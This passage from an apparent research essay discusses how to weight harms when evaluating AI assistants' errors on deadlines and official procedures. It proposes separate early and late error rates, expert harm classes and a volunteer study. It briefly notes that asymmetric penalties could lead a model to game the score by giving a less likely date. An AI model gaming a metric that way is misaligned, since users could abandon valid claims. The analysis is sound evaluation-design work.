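Lower penalties for early dates can also reward a model for giving the less likely date. Suppose a limit is either 14 or 30 days, and the model can't determine which. It loses 5 points for saying "14 days" when the limit is 30, and 20 points for saying "30 days" when the limit is 14. If those were the only two options, the model would score better by saying "14 days" whenever it estimated the chance of 14 at more than about 22%. It would then often give the date it rated less likely, and some people would give up while they still had two weeks left.

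A correct referral scores zero points, which makes it the model's better choice in most of these cases. Answering "14 days" is better only if the chance that the deadline is 14 days is above 83%, and answering "30 days" is better only if that chance is below 5%. Reporting early and late errors separately would expose a developer who shifted every date forward anyway. AcuityBench similarly reports separate rates for overstating and understating urgency.

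Developers might also neglect questions with low weights, where most everyday mistakes occur, so reports should give the ordinary error rate beside the weighted one. Feng and colleagues publish both for their science test, partly so that people can compare the results with older tests. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* uses unweighted error rates for its main results. A weighted score should also equal the ordinary one when every weight is 1, as the measure of text-recognition errors in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) does.

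### Different people, different stakes

The same wrong deadline might make one person lose £20 and another lose their home. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on what the user knows, what alternatives they have and whether someone corrects the error in time, and that a general test can't fully specify any of these. A test of official procedures can specify more of them by describing the person in the question. The carer might have a refusal letter dated 1 March, no savings and no adviser. Another version could describe someone with a lawyer, for whom the same error might do only medium harm.

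Weights based purely on money would favour richer people, because a wrong date for a large tax refund would count for more than one for a small weekly benefit. This is another reason to define classes by what happens to the person, such as losing their main income. People also differ in how likely they are to check an answer. An evaluator could therefore ask advisers who work with people who have trouble reading, or who read official pages in a second language, to classify the errors separately. If their classifications differed from the other experts', the evaluator could publish a score for each group.

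### Harmful opinions

A test of only procedural questions would miss the damage from bad judgements, and a good score on it could make an assistant look safer than it is. The formula applies to errors of judgement and errors of fact in the same way. Telling someone with symptoms of a blocked lung artery "This can wait" has a high *a*, a very large *L* and an *s* close to 1, so the error would get a heavy weight. "You have a strong case" might get a light weight when a challenge is free and a heavy one when it means giving up a settlement.

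Opinions are harder to mark than deadlines because they have no reference answer. Experts could instead mark whether the answer had enough information to support its opinion, and what a reader who believed it would probably do. They would disagree about this more often than about dates, so opinions should have their own score. A combined score would hide that disagreement and make the estimate of harm from opinions look as reliable as the estimate for deadlines.

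### Testing the weights on people

The classes that experts assign to errors are still predictions about what people do. Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates come from experts' ratings of selected cases and do not measure how often patients are harmed. The experiment suggested earlier for comparing deadlines with opinions could be extended to test the weights directly.

Researchers could pay volunteers to take part in a six-week study with a realistic claim process. Each person would receive a letter refusing a £30 bonus and could challenge the refusal by sending a short form within two weeks. An official-looking website would give the true rules, and a staffed phone line would answer questions. Everyone would also get an answer from an AI assistant, which the researchers would choose at random from these:

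- the right deadline and steps
- a deadline that is too late
- a deadline that is too early
- the right deadline with a required document missing
- the right deadline with an imaginary Act
- a baseless judgement that the challenge is not worth making
- a bare refusal
- a referral to the phone line

The researchers would record who opened the website or rang the office, which gives *b*, and who followed the assistant's answer, which gives *a*. The bonuses people lost would give *L*. Some late forms would be accepted if the person asked for more time and gave a reason, so the study could also measure *s*. Participants would agree beforehand to take part knowing that some of the information might be wrong, and the researchers would pay everyone the full bonus afterwards.

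Before starting, the researchers would publish the experts' classes and the prediction that heavy errors will cause several times as much loss as medium ones, and light errors hardly any. If the baseless judgement caused as much loss as the late deadline, the experts would have to move it up a class, and the claim that false deadlines do more harm than false opinions would look weaker.

The study could confirm heavy weights much more easily than light ones. Suppose 5% of people miss the deadline after a correct answer and 20% miss it after an answer that gives too late a date. With about 75 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If citing the imaginary Act raised the share only from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,000 people in each group. The researchers could therefore show that the imaginary Act does much less harm than the late date, but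 not whether its weight should be 1 or 2.

Study participants also have less at stake with a £30 bonus than a carer has with their income, and they may be more alert than people at home. Advice organisations could ask every client who has missed a deadline where they got the date, and record what the client lost and later recovered. Those records would show real losses, but would leave out people who never asked for help.
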